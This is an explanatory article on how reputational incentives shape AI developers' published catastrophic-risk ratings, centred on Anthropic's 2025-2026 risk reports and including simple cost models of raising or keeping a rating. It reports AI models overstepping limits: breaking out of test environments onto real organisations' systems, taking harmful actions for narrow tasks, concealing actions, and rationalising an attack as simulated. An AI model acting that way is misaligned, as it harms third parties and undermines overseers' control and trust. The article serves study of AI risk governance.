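# Reputational incentives and upward revisions of AI developers' own risk ratings

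## What a developer's risk rating says, and what counts as raising it

Some companies that build advanced AI models publish their own judgement of how likely those models are to contribute to a catastrophe. This self-assessed risk rating is usually a word or short phrase, such as "very low" or "low". No outside body sets the scale or assigns the rating. The developer decides when to change the rating and how to explain the change, and everyone else has to work out whether it reflects something about the models, the developer, or both.

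On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Companies do not often rate themselves worse than they think their arguments support, and their reasons for doing so depend on what the rating means and who reads it.

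### The documents and their readers

Ratings appear in risk reports, which people often confuse with system cards. A system card comes out with a new model and describes that model's test results and behaviour, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) did for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. A risk report covers the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered every model the company ran, including those it used only internally, and weighed the models' capabilities against their safeguards. An alarming system card and a reassuring risk report can therefore both be accurate if the safeguards are good.

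Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, staff specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing the company, normally receive the report after that. A new report is due every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

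In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) chose the term "risk report" over "safety case" because they were describing what they took the risk to be, without arguing that it had fallen below a level fixed in advance. A rating in such a report therefore describes the risk and has no pass mark.

Readers want different things from a risk report. Customers have to decide how much access to give a model, and investors care about delays and liability. Regulators have an interest because California, New York and the European Union all require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. Anthropic promises the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with what they see at work. Rivals read the report too, and Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. Outside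 reviewers may see more than the public does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication.

Many others learn of the rating second-hand, and some of the accounts they read contain errors. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change correctly. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), relaying another outlet, placed the raised rating under "Threat Model 2" and described it as covering smaller hazards than biological weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists misalignment as the first threat model, and the company rates it because the outcome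 could be catastrophic. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary published by the organization's incident monitor, said that Anthropic was withholding its internal "Model 2" because of these concerns. Anthropic had told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

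The main text of Anthropic's policy adds no duties when a risk rating rises from "very low" to "low". Heavier duties start at higher levels of risk. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and defends continuing partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of its efforts to warn the public. If that defence plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The policy requires outside review when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also require a review, public or private, whatever the rating, though it did not ask for one of the August report. Moving from "very low" to "low" therefore has mostly informal effects, such as headlines,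 awkward questions from customers and legislators, and arguments among staff.

### Rating, probability, threshold and precaution

A private probability is the probability a person or team actually assigns to an outcome. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one. The figure does not contradict a rating of "low", because the researcher was speaking of AI in general and the rating covers Anthropic's present models. Even when the subject is the same, the published rating can differ from every private probability held at the company, because several people had to agree on it, knowing that outsiders would read it.

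A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. It is a level of dangerous ability that, under the developer's own policy, calls for stronger safeguards. The rating concerns the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place, so ability and rating can point in opposite directions. Anthropic's assessments of February 2026, which centred on its model Claude Opus 4.6, show this:

| Threat | What Anthropic judged about its models | Rating |
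|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | In heavy internal use; no dangerous, coherent goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Far from fully automating the work | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | High levels of relevant knowledge; enhanced protections on the strongest model | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced groups | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

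Anthropic gave the highest risk rating to novel weapons, although it thought its best model could not yet provide the relevant help. It rated known weapons lower, even though the model had enough knowledge for the company to apply enhanced protections to it.

A precautionary classification means treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is not. OpenAI reasoned this way in the summer of 2026 when it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. Anthropic had taken a milder step in February. According to its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but found this "increasingly difficult" to establish with confidence. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

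Such a step changes who bears the burden of proof. It doesn't mean the developer has found that the danger has grown. Because it brings stronger safeguards, it may even leave the remaining risk lower than before. In that case, an observer who reads it as a raised rating would be wrong about which way the risk had moved.

### Words without numbers

None of the four February ratings came with a probability. Anthropic also did not strictly distinguish "low" from "very low". Its table had three entries of "very low" and one of "low", but directly below it Anthropic summarized the risks as "low for each of our priority threat models".

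A developer's published risk rating can stay the same while its estimate of the risk rises a great deal. Suppose a developer privately uses "very low" for a yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1 per cent, and "low" for anything from there up to 2 per cent. If its estimate rises tenfold, from 0.15 per cent in January to 1.5 per cent in June, the published rating is "low" on both dates. A competitor with the same scale whose estimate goes from 0.09 to 0.11 per cent, a rise of a little over a fifth, has to announce a higher rating, and the press will write about the competitor.

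Anthropic's August report was more formal than its predecessor, though not more numerical. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through its definitions. Risk is the expected catastrophic harm that nothing stops, and each component of it is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that goes unmitigated

Anthropic then argued for phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which cannot be multiplied. If the chance rises from 2 to 4.3 per cent, the expected harm from 10 to 21.5 units and the unmitigated share from 10 to 21.5 per cent, their product rises about tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 units. Yet each factor has little more than doubled, and a reasonable person might describe each in the same words as before.

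### Four reasons for an upward change

Here, an upward revision means that a developer publishes a higher risk rating than before for the same threat on the same scale. Each rating covers the threat from all the developer's models together, so a new model can cause a revision. The conclusion an outsider should draw from a revision depends heavily on its cause.

**New evidence of danger.** Suppose a developer searches its old logs and finds that a model has been quietly altering the results of safety experiments. The model hasn't changed since last month, but the developer now has reason to think it is more dangerous than it had believed.

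**Greater uncertainty.** A developer may raise its risk rating because it has less trust in its assessment of its models, even if the assessment itself is roughly unchanged. Anthropic presented its August 2026 revision this way. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. It later discussed these incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

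A numerical example shows how the company's two statements can be consistent. Suppose a developer has an argument that the yearly risk is 0.05 per cent, and that the risk is 2 per cent if the argument is flawed. If the developer is 99 per cent confident in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2, or about 0.07 per cent. If some incidents then reduce its confidence to 90 per cent, the overall risk becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.25 per cent. If the line between "very low" and "low" is 0.1 per cent, the rating should go up, even though the argument for the old rating is still probably right. Anthropic published no such numbers, so the example shows only that its position was coherent. A developer that mainly wanted to protect itself from later blame could have chosen the same rating.

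An incident is also evidence, so there is no sharp line between incidents and new evidence. The useful distinction is between learning that a model is worse than the developer thought and learning that the developer's methods might miss this if it were true.

In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged the increase in the text but kept the rating at "very low", so the change does not count as an upward revision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic, in the accompanying system card, called the model both its best aligned to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because people give a more capable model harder tasks with less supervision,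 and its failures, though rarer, can do more damage.

In August Anthropic also corrected its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, from "very low" to "low". It had since found that, for eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models. The February assessment had not considered those platforms. This kind of correction is a restatement of what the developer should have said at the time. The present risk may well be lower, because the developer has since closed the gap.

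A change to the scale is none of these. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company stated that its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Comparing a verdict under the new wording with one under the old does not show whether the models have become safer. Thezvi expects developers to move the line again when a model technically crosses it but looks harmless. Likewise, a rating that rises because the developer has redrawn its categories does not by itself show that the models have become more dangerous.

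The August misalignment rating may not cover the same threat as the February one. In February the threat was called "sabotage", and Anthropic's description of it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August it had a new name and, on thezvi's reading, excluded honest mistakes. The revision still counts as upward, because if the narrower threat deserves "low", a broader one that contains it deserves at least that rating.

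### Competence, candour and care

Reputation here means what a given audience believes about a developer's competence, candour and care. Competence is the developer's ability to find out how dangerous its models are and keep them under control. Candour is its willingness to tell others what it knows, including what reflects badly on it. Care is its willingness to accept delay or expense to reduce the risk. Each audience forms its own view of each quality, and a single announcement can move those views in different directions.

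Thezvi, for example, thought better of Anthropic's openness after the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He agreed with the higher rating but was scathing about Anthropic's competence. Anthropic relied on the claim that its monitoring would catch a model that went badly wrong, and he pointed to 141,006 occasions on which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet. Anthropic noticed these only after trouble at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests.

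Whether Anthropic was taking more care was also a separate question. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, and quoted an analyst who thought it notable that a company near the front of the field would decline to pause internally while others held back. Someone who takes a raised rating at face value may well ask why work continues at the same speed, though an investor may find that reassuring.

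Not everyone shared thezvi's view of the company's candour. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about the three incidents, the office of US Representative Casar objected to the assurance that the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial products would have prevented them. It argued that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs.

A developer can also lose standing by leaving a rating low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the February rating of "very low" for that threat.

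## The upward revisions of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low" in four documents before it changed the wording to "low" in August 2026. During that time its models became much more capable, and the ratings came to cover more of them. Until August, the only part of the rating that reflected these changes was the qualifying phrase after "very low".

### Four ratings of "very low"

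The first rating came in the pilot report of 28 October 2025, in which Bowman and colleagues found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by AI would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose, and they rated only deployed models. Much of the evidence was more than two months old at publication because it dated from before 20 August, when the team finished the draft it sent to reviewers (Anthropic, 2025).

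In February 2026 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and it used the same phrase in its company-wide risk report that month. Anthropic had dropped the word "fully", which may mean nothing. It matters more that the company-wide report also covered internal models. Either those models added almost nothing to the risk, or "very low" was broad enough to include the risk they added.

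On 7 April Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely, but it expected to have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low.

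### The August 2026 revision

The August report came out on the 14th and covered the period up to 15 July. According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". At least three disclosures fit that description:

- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had gone on to reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
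- On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the company's own three incidents, each involving a different organisation's systems.
- On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

All three disclosures came after the 15 July cut-off. This may explain how Anthropic could raise the rating while standing by its arguments. If staff had built most of their case on evidence up to mid-July, the disclosures would have given them reason to doubt a case they had already made. The dates also mean that the public knew about the incidents before the rating changed.

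The Next Web oversimplified when it concluded that Anthropic had raised the rating because of uncertainty and not because of new evidence. On 31 August Anthropic blamed its own incidents and the institute's on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards. The second closely resembles what it had reported about Mythos Preview in April, when it thought the effect on risk was small. The incidents therefore showed a known trait, not a new one, leading models into the systems of real organisations. However, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

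Whether Anthropic's arguments supported a "very low" rating depends on what they covered. They dealt mainly with misalignment that nobody had introduced on purpose. For the misalignment it already knew about, Anthropic argued that the expected harm was low and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of it. It made the same argument, less confidently, about unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and it considered unknown misalignment across a broad range of situations very unlikely. If safeguards prevent most of an expected harm that is already low, the remaining risk is very low, and the sum of several such risks may still be very low.

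This sum excluded deliberately engineered misalignment, which a saboteur might introduce by tampering with training data. Anthropic rated that risk separately, as "low". Thezvi objected that this alone put the overall rating at "low" or above, since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He himself leaned towards "medium". Anthropic could reply that "very low" covered only accidental misalignment. But then the overall rating should have been "low" even without the incidents, and the stated reason for the change explains less than it seems to.

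Anthropic also published a review of this assessment by Mythos 5, one of the models being assessed. It gave an instance of the model access to internal documents, message channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 noted its own conflict of interest and described the section as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. First, one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which the argument relied on, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, and said that with more time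 it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail.

This review revealed that the decision to raise the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways. No strict line separates "low" from "very low", so the evidence alone could not have settled the matter. The disagreement suggests that raising the rating was not a routine gesture that everyone in management welcomed. But the review did not report who took which side or why. Safety staff may have overcome commercial objections, or cautious managers may have overruled specialists who thought the old rating was right.

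### The correction of February's rating

Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons because it doubted its own methods. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on the contractor platforms while the filters were not running there. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even attackers in its less capable category.

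The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts. The model it used for this flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

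Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It still restated the February rating as "low", because the discovery had made it think that similar unknown problems were more likely. The higher rating therefore doesn't imply that anyone had come closer to building a weapon.

The correction complicates any comparison between the two reports. Thezvi gives the August rating for biological risk as low but not negligible. That is higher than the rating Anthropic published in February, but the same as the one it now thinks it should have published then. The gap ended in April, but the corrected rating did not appear until August.

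### The less noticed rise

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) "very low" in February and raised it to "low" at some point between its February and August reports. Accounts of the August report disagree about this change. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four ratings rose and the one for automated R&D stayed at "low". The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic used the two phrases loosely in February.

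| Threat | February 2026, as published | August 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low | Upward revision |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low | Upward revision |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | Restatement of February's rating as low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low | No change in the rating, but a new threshold |

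Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment of automated R&D than in earlier ones. According to a passage that Axios quoted, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In a newer test, models have to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Thezvi reports scores of 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

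This rating thus rose because Anthropic had partly lost its ability to measure the danger and because its remaining measurements indicated greater danger. Anthropic also faced criticism from METR (2026), which had already found the case for "very low" inadequate. The August rating brought Anthropic closer to METR's view, although the order of events does not prove that the criticism caused the change.

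### OpenAI and Astra

In the same month, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over cyber capabilities it could not rule out. It had disclosed the incident involving Hugging Face less than a month earlier, but Axios, which reported the delay, did not connect the two.

This was a precautionary classification of one model's abilities and not an upward revision, but it affected OpenAI's business more directly than the August ratings affected Anthropic's. Anthropic raised its published estimate of the danger without broadly slowing development, while OpenAI gave up time in a competitive market. Observers may give Anthropic more credit if they care mostly about candour, or OpenAI more if they care mostly about restraint.

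OpenAI has since released Astra. The release alone does not show whether further testing ruled out the critical capabilities or whether OpenAI decided that its safeguards could contain them. If testing ruled them out, the delay was a false alarm, though perhaps a reasonable one; otherwise, the danger was real and the delay gave OpenAI time to deal with it.

A developer can revise a rating only if it has published one. When GovAI assessed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, it still hoped that other companies would adopt risk reports. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic dominates this record partly because it reports so much, so ranking developers by their number of upward revisions would penalise those that publish ratings.

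### Changing the threshold

A developer may avoid raising a published rating by changing the threshold it uses to judge its models. Anthropic did this for novel weapons with version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May 2026. In August, Anthropic thought its models might give significant help, which would have been hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold under the old wording. The new threshold is whether AI can replace scarce experts. The models fell short of it, and the rating stayed at "low".

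The rating also depends on safeguards, so crossing the old threshold would not automatically have raised it. But without the new wording, Anthropic would have had to explain why the risk was no higher than in February even though its models had become dangerous enough to cross the threshold.

Anthropic wrote in the policy's change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". A sensible argument for the change is that an AI model that is good at biology will help almost anyone who does biology, so a threshold based on significant help could catch models that add little to the danger of a catastrophe. A model that can stand in for scarce experts is more worrying, because the shortage of experts is one of the main things that stops these weapons from being built. Thezvi accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others. He also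 pointed out that a group might be held up by only one or two obstacles, in which case a little help could matter a great deal.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary, reports that under version 3.1 of the policy, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In August, Anthropic described such a doubling as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the threat had already arrived. It was most worried about a feedback loop producing the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale within a year.

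The gap between the warning and the threat may be small. Suppose ordinary progress is equivalent to a tenfold increase in scale each year. At twice that pace, a year brings two tenfold increases, or a hundredfold increase. At three times that pace, it brings a thousandfold increase, the bottom of Anthropic's range. On these assumed figures, a developer that waited for a clear doubling before raising its rating would have little time left.

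A doubling is also hard to confirm, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. Anthropic thought its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If METR is right, a developer's models can cross such a threshold while a rating of "low" is still justified, so the rating won't necessarily rise when they cross it.

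Thezvi did not object to every change of this kind. He argued that a developer that could never relax a rule would have to write weak rules from the start, but that it should need much stronger reasons to relax one than it does now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. He also expected developers to treat an obviously risky model as past a threshold even if it technically was not. Anthropic changed its weapons threshold seven weeks after the Mythos Preview assessment and eleven weeks before the August report, but these dates do not establish whether it made the change because a model was about to cross the threshold.

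### Risk compared with competitors

The need for an upward revision can also disappear if a developer measures its risk against that of its rivals. Anthropic's February report distinguished marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose, from absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

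A developer's marginal risk can be much lower than the total risk. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and a terrorist turned away by one can go to another. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent. If one developer withdrew its model, the risk would still be about 2 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is close to zero, and each could honestly publish a marginal rating of "very low". If all five models then improve equally and the yearly risk rises to 6 per cent, none of those ratings has to change.

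A marginal rating can improve even as the danger grows. Suppose one developer reaches the more dangerous level first, and its model alone raises the yearly risk from 2 to 6 per cent, a marginal risk of 4 percentage points. Once its rivals catch up, its marginal risk falls almost to zero, although its model is no safer and more people now have access to a similar one.

This matters most for misuse, where one company's model can replace another's, and less for misalignment inside a developer's own business. If Anthropic stopped using its models to write its code, those models could no longer sabotage that code, whatever its competitors did. A developer would therefore find it harder to cite competitors as a reason to leave a misalignment rating unchanged.

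The case for marginal risk is that it describes the difference a developer's decision would make. If withdrawing a model would barely reduce the danger, the size of the total danger is a poor reason to withdraw it. In February Anthropic defended its continued development by arguing that staying in business allowed it to do potentially beneficial things. But if every developer reasons this way, all five in the example carry on and nobody takes responsibility for the 6 per cent. Using absolute risk helps prevent this, since it would have risen from 2 to 6 per cent for each of them.

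Anthropic addresses both marginal and absolute risk in the body of its reports, which thezvi welcomed, but its February summary table gave a single phrase for each threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but feared that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that copied the marginal measure without the absolute one could keep rating its risk "very low" as long as its rivals were equally dangerous.

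## What it costs to raise, keep or lower a rating

A developer that has come to think its models are more dangerous can raise its risk rating, or keep the rating and hope that nothing goes wrong before the next report. Raising the rating hurts the developer immediately, while keeping it does no damage unless an incident or a critic discredits the rating, when the damage may be much greater. Events in summer 2026 give some evidence of the size of these effects, but people were reacting to Anthropic's incidents and to its higher rating in the same few weeks, so the two reactions are easy to confuse.

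### What raising costs

The most visible drawback of raising a rating is the headlines. According to The Next Web, most of the coverage of Anthropic's August report led with the higher misalignment rating. The OECD monitor, a public database, also logged the news of Anthropic's self-assessment as an AI incident or hazard.

But Anthropic had attracted alarming headlines with the lower rating too. In February, when it called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", Axios published *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In tests, two Claude models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Axios reported Anthropic's view of the risk as "low, but not negligible", without the "very", so anyone who relied on the article would have seen no change when the rating became "low" in August. The only harm from raising the rating is the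 bad press that Anthropic would have avoided by keeping the old one, and the August report gave journalists plenty of other material. The Next Web led with the missing bioweapon filters, which it considered more serious.

Investors may have cared even less. By late October Anthropic was planning to offer shares to the public, and it warned prospective buyers that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). That warning is more frightening than a statement that the risk is low. A company willing to give it to investors, whether from candour, legal caution or both, probably did not fear that changing a rating from "very low" to "low" would put them off.

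Official inquiries may be more serious. On 10 August Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic 17 questions about the incidents, raised the possibility of negligence and called for congressional hearings. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 House Democrats behind this letter and a similar one to OpenAI. Anthropic raised its rating four days after Casar's letter, so the new rating cannot have prompted the inquiry.

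The higher rating could still have made the inquiry worse. Anthropic replied to the questions on 24 August, and on 2 September Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because the company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. By then the higher rating had been public for nearly three weeks. Casar could have quoted it to press Anthropic, but he did not mention it. He asked whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review, and whether the company would hold back training runs or deployments until METR had finished an independent review of the incidents.

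OpenAI is a useful comparison because it had a similar incident but had not announced a higher rating of this kind. Representative Casar's press release, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), quotes the same rebuke to both companies, that they were not treating the incidents "with the seriousness required". If the higher rating had drawn much of the criticism, Anthropic should have faced harsher criticism because of it. Anthropic did face more pointed demands, but Casar made them because OpenAI had published a full technical report on 26 August and had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. This comparison covers only one legislator and two companies, so it can't rule out a small effect.

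OpenAI's measures also show how disruptive delay can be. OpenAI held the training run, quarantined the research model at the centre of its incident, and had already slowed the release of Astra. No risk rating triggered these measures. But if a developer's policy required such measures at a higher rating, raising the rating would burden it far more than it did Anthropic, whose move to "low" brought no new duties.

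Raising a rating can also look like an admission that the last one was wrong. Anthropic admitted this outright when it restated its February rating for chemical and biological weapons, and The Next Web wrote that the company had "changed its own homework". It admitted much less about misalignment, where it dropped its "very low" rating but wrote that its arguments probably still supported it. It could also have pointed to the stronger models it had trained since February. Developers nearly always have this excuse, because their models keep changing.

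### What keeping and lowering cost

A rating that a developer keeps can lose credibility without any incident, as the February rating for automated R&D did when METR found the case for it inadequate. In November, METR questioned whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold, after seeing a private version of the August report and extensive other data. A developer that keeps a favourable rating while giving reviewers this much access runs a real risk of being publicly contradicted.

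Incidents should do more damage, and those of 2026 happened while Anthropic's rating for misalignment was still "very low". Casar's two letters did not use this rating against the company, but they did use its more specific assurances. Anthropic had attributed the three incidents to operational failures because, it said, the models had believed their internet access was simulated. Its published evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. Casar pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. In September he added that Mythos 5 had recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

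Casar may have passed over the rating because "very low" is hard to refute. The rating describes the chance of a catastrophe, and the incidents were not catastrophes. But a single incident can disprove a claim that monitoring will catch a misbehaving model, or that a test environment has no internet access. The rating may therefore matter less to a developer's reputation than the specific claims the developer publishes to support it.

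Lowering a rating exposes the developer to the same criticism if an incident follows, probably harsher because the decision was recent. It may reassure customers, but even before any incident, critics will ask whether the company has found better evidence or wants permission to move faster.

### A model with two ratings

A simple calculation shows how these costs might combine. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars or anything else the developer cares about.

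There are two ratings. If an incident happens within a year, it costs the developer 100 if its rating was the lower one, and 40 if its rating was the higher one, because people are more forgiving when it has warned them. Raising the rating costs 6 now, whether or not anything happens. If *p* is the chance of an incident, the expected costs are:

keep the lower rating: 100 × *p*

raise it: 6 + 40 × *p*

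Raising is cheaper when 60 × *p* is more than 6, which means when *p* is above 10 per cent.

Suppose a developer that already has the higher rating would gain 3 by lowering it, from reassured customers and less awkward publicity, but would add 60 to the cost of any incident. It lowers its rating only if 60 × *p* is less than 3, that is, if *p* is below 5 per cent.

A developer that puts the chance of an incident between 5 and 10 per cent, the inaction band, keeps whichever rating it already has. Two developers that both put the chance at 7 per cent can therefore publish different ratings indefinitely because one of them had a scare some years ago. A developer whose estimate rises from 4 to 9 per cent also keeps its rating, even though its estimate has more than doubled.

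The band exists because a developer loses more by raising its rating than it gains by lowering it. If it lost only 3 by raising, both bars would be at 5 per cent and the band would disappear. Something like this may have happened in August 2026. The incidents were already in the news, so Anthropic had suffered much of the embarrassment before it raised the rating, and it probably lost little more by raising it. If so, developers will tend to raise their ratings soon after public incidents, even if their staff had reasons for concern much earlier.

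Delay has the opposite effect. If raising the rating also forces a delay that costs 12, the total cost of raising is 18, and the developer raises only if the chance of an incident is above 30 per cent. Delay might also make lowering more tempting. If lowering spared the developer a delay of the same size, the gain would be 15, and the developer would lower its rating whenever the chance was below 25 per cent. Attaching heavy duties to a higher rating can therefore leave more developers with the lower one, at levels of risk where they would otherwise have raised it.

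All of this depends on the gap of 60 between the two penalties, and the Casar letters are weak evidence for a gap that large. If people are almost as angry with a developer that had warned them, so that its penalty for an incident is 90 instead of 40, the gap is only 10. The chance of an incident must then be 60 per cent for raising the rating to reduce the expected penalty by 6. Reviewers and bloggers who read the reports closely probably distinguish between a developer that warned them and one that didn't, but it is less clear that legislators or the general public do.

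### Harm to outsiders, hidden incidents and waiting

So far the calculation has counted only the developer's own losses. Suppose an incident also does 1,000 of harm to other people. If nobody acts on the rating, this harm doesn't affect which rating is better, because it is the same either way. But it matters a lot if raising the rating makes an incident less likely.

Suppose that raising the rating costs 18, including the delay, and that the safeguards added during the delay halve the chance of an incident. The developer compares 100 × *p* with 18 + 20 × *p*, and raises its rating if *p* is above 22.5 per cent. Someone who also counted the harm to outsiders would compare 1,100 × *p* with 18 + 520 × *p*, and would want the rating raised if *p* is above about 3.1 per cent. Between those two thresholds, the developer serves its own interest by keeping its rating unchanged, even though this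 is worse for everyone else. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the general point that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks, given how much money and power is at stake.

If a catastrophe destroyed the company, it would lose everything whichever rating it had published, so the penalty would be almost the same under either rating. Fear for its reputation therefore gives a developer much less reason to raise its rating ahead of the catastrophes the rating is supposed to describe than ahead of an embarrassing incident it expects to survive.

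An incident does not damage the developer's reputation if nobody traces it to the developer. If outsiders trace only one incident in four, the expected gap falls from 60 to 15. The developer then raises its rating when it puts the chance of an incident above 40 per cent, and lowers it when it puts the chance below 20 per cent. If outsiders trace fewer than one in ten, it would not raise its rating even if an incident were certain.

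| Case | Raises the rating if the chance of an incident is above | Lowers it if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 10% | 5% |
| Raising forces a delay costing 12 | 30% | 5% |
| As above, and lowering spares a similar delay | 30% | 25% |
| Outsiders trace one incident in four | 40% | 20% |

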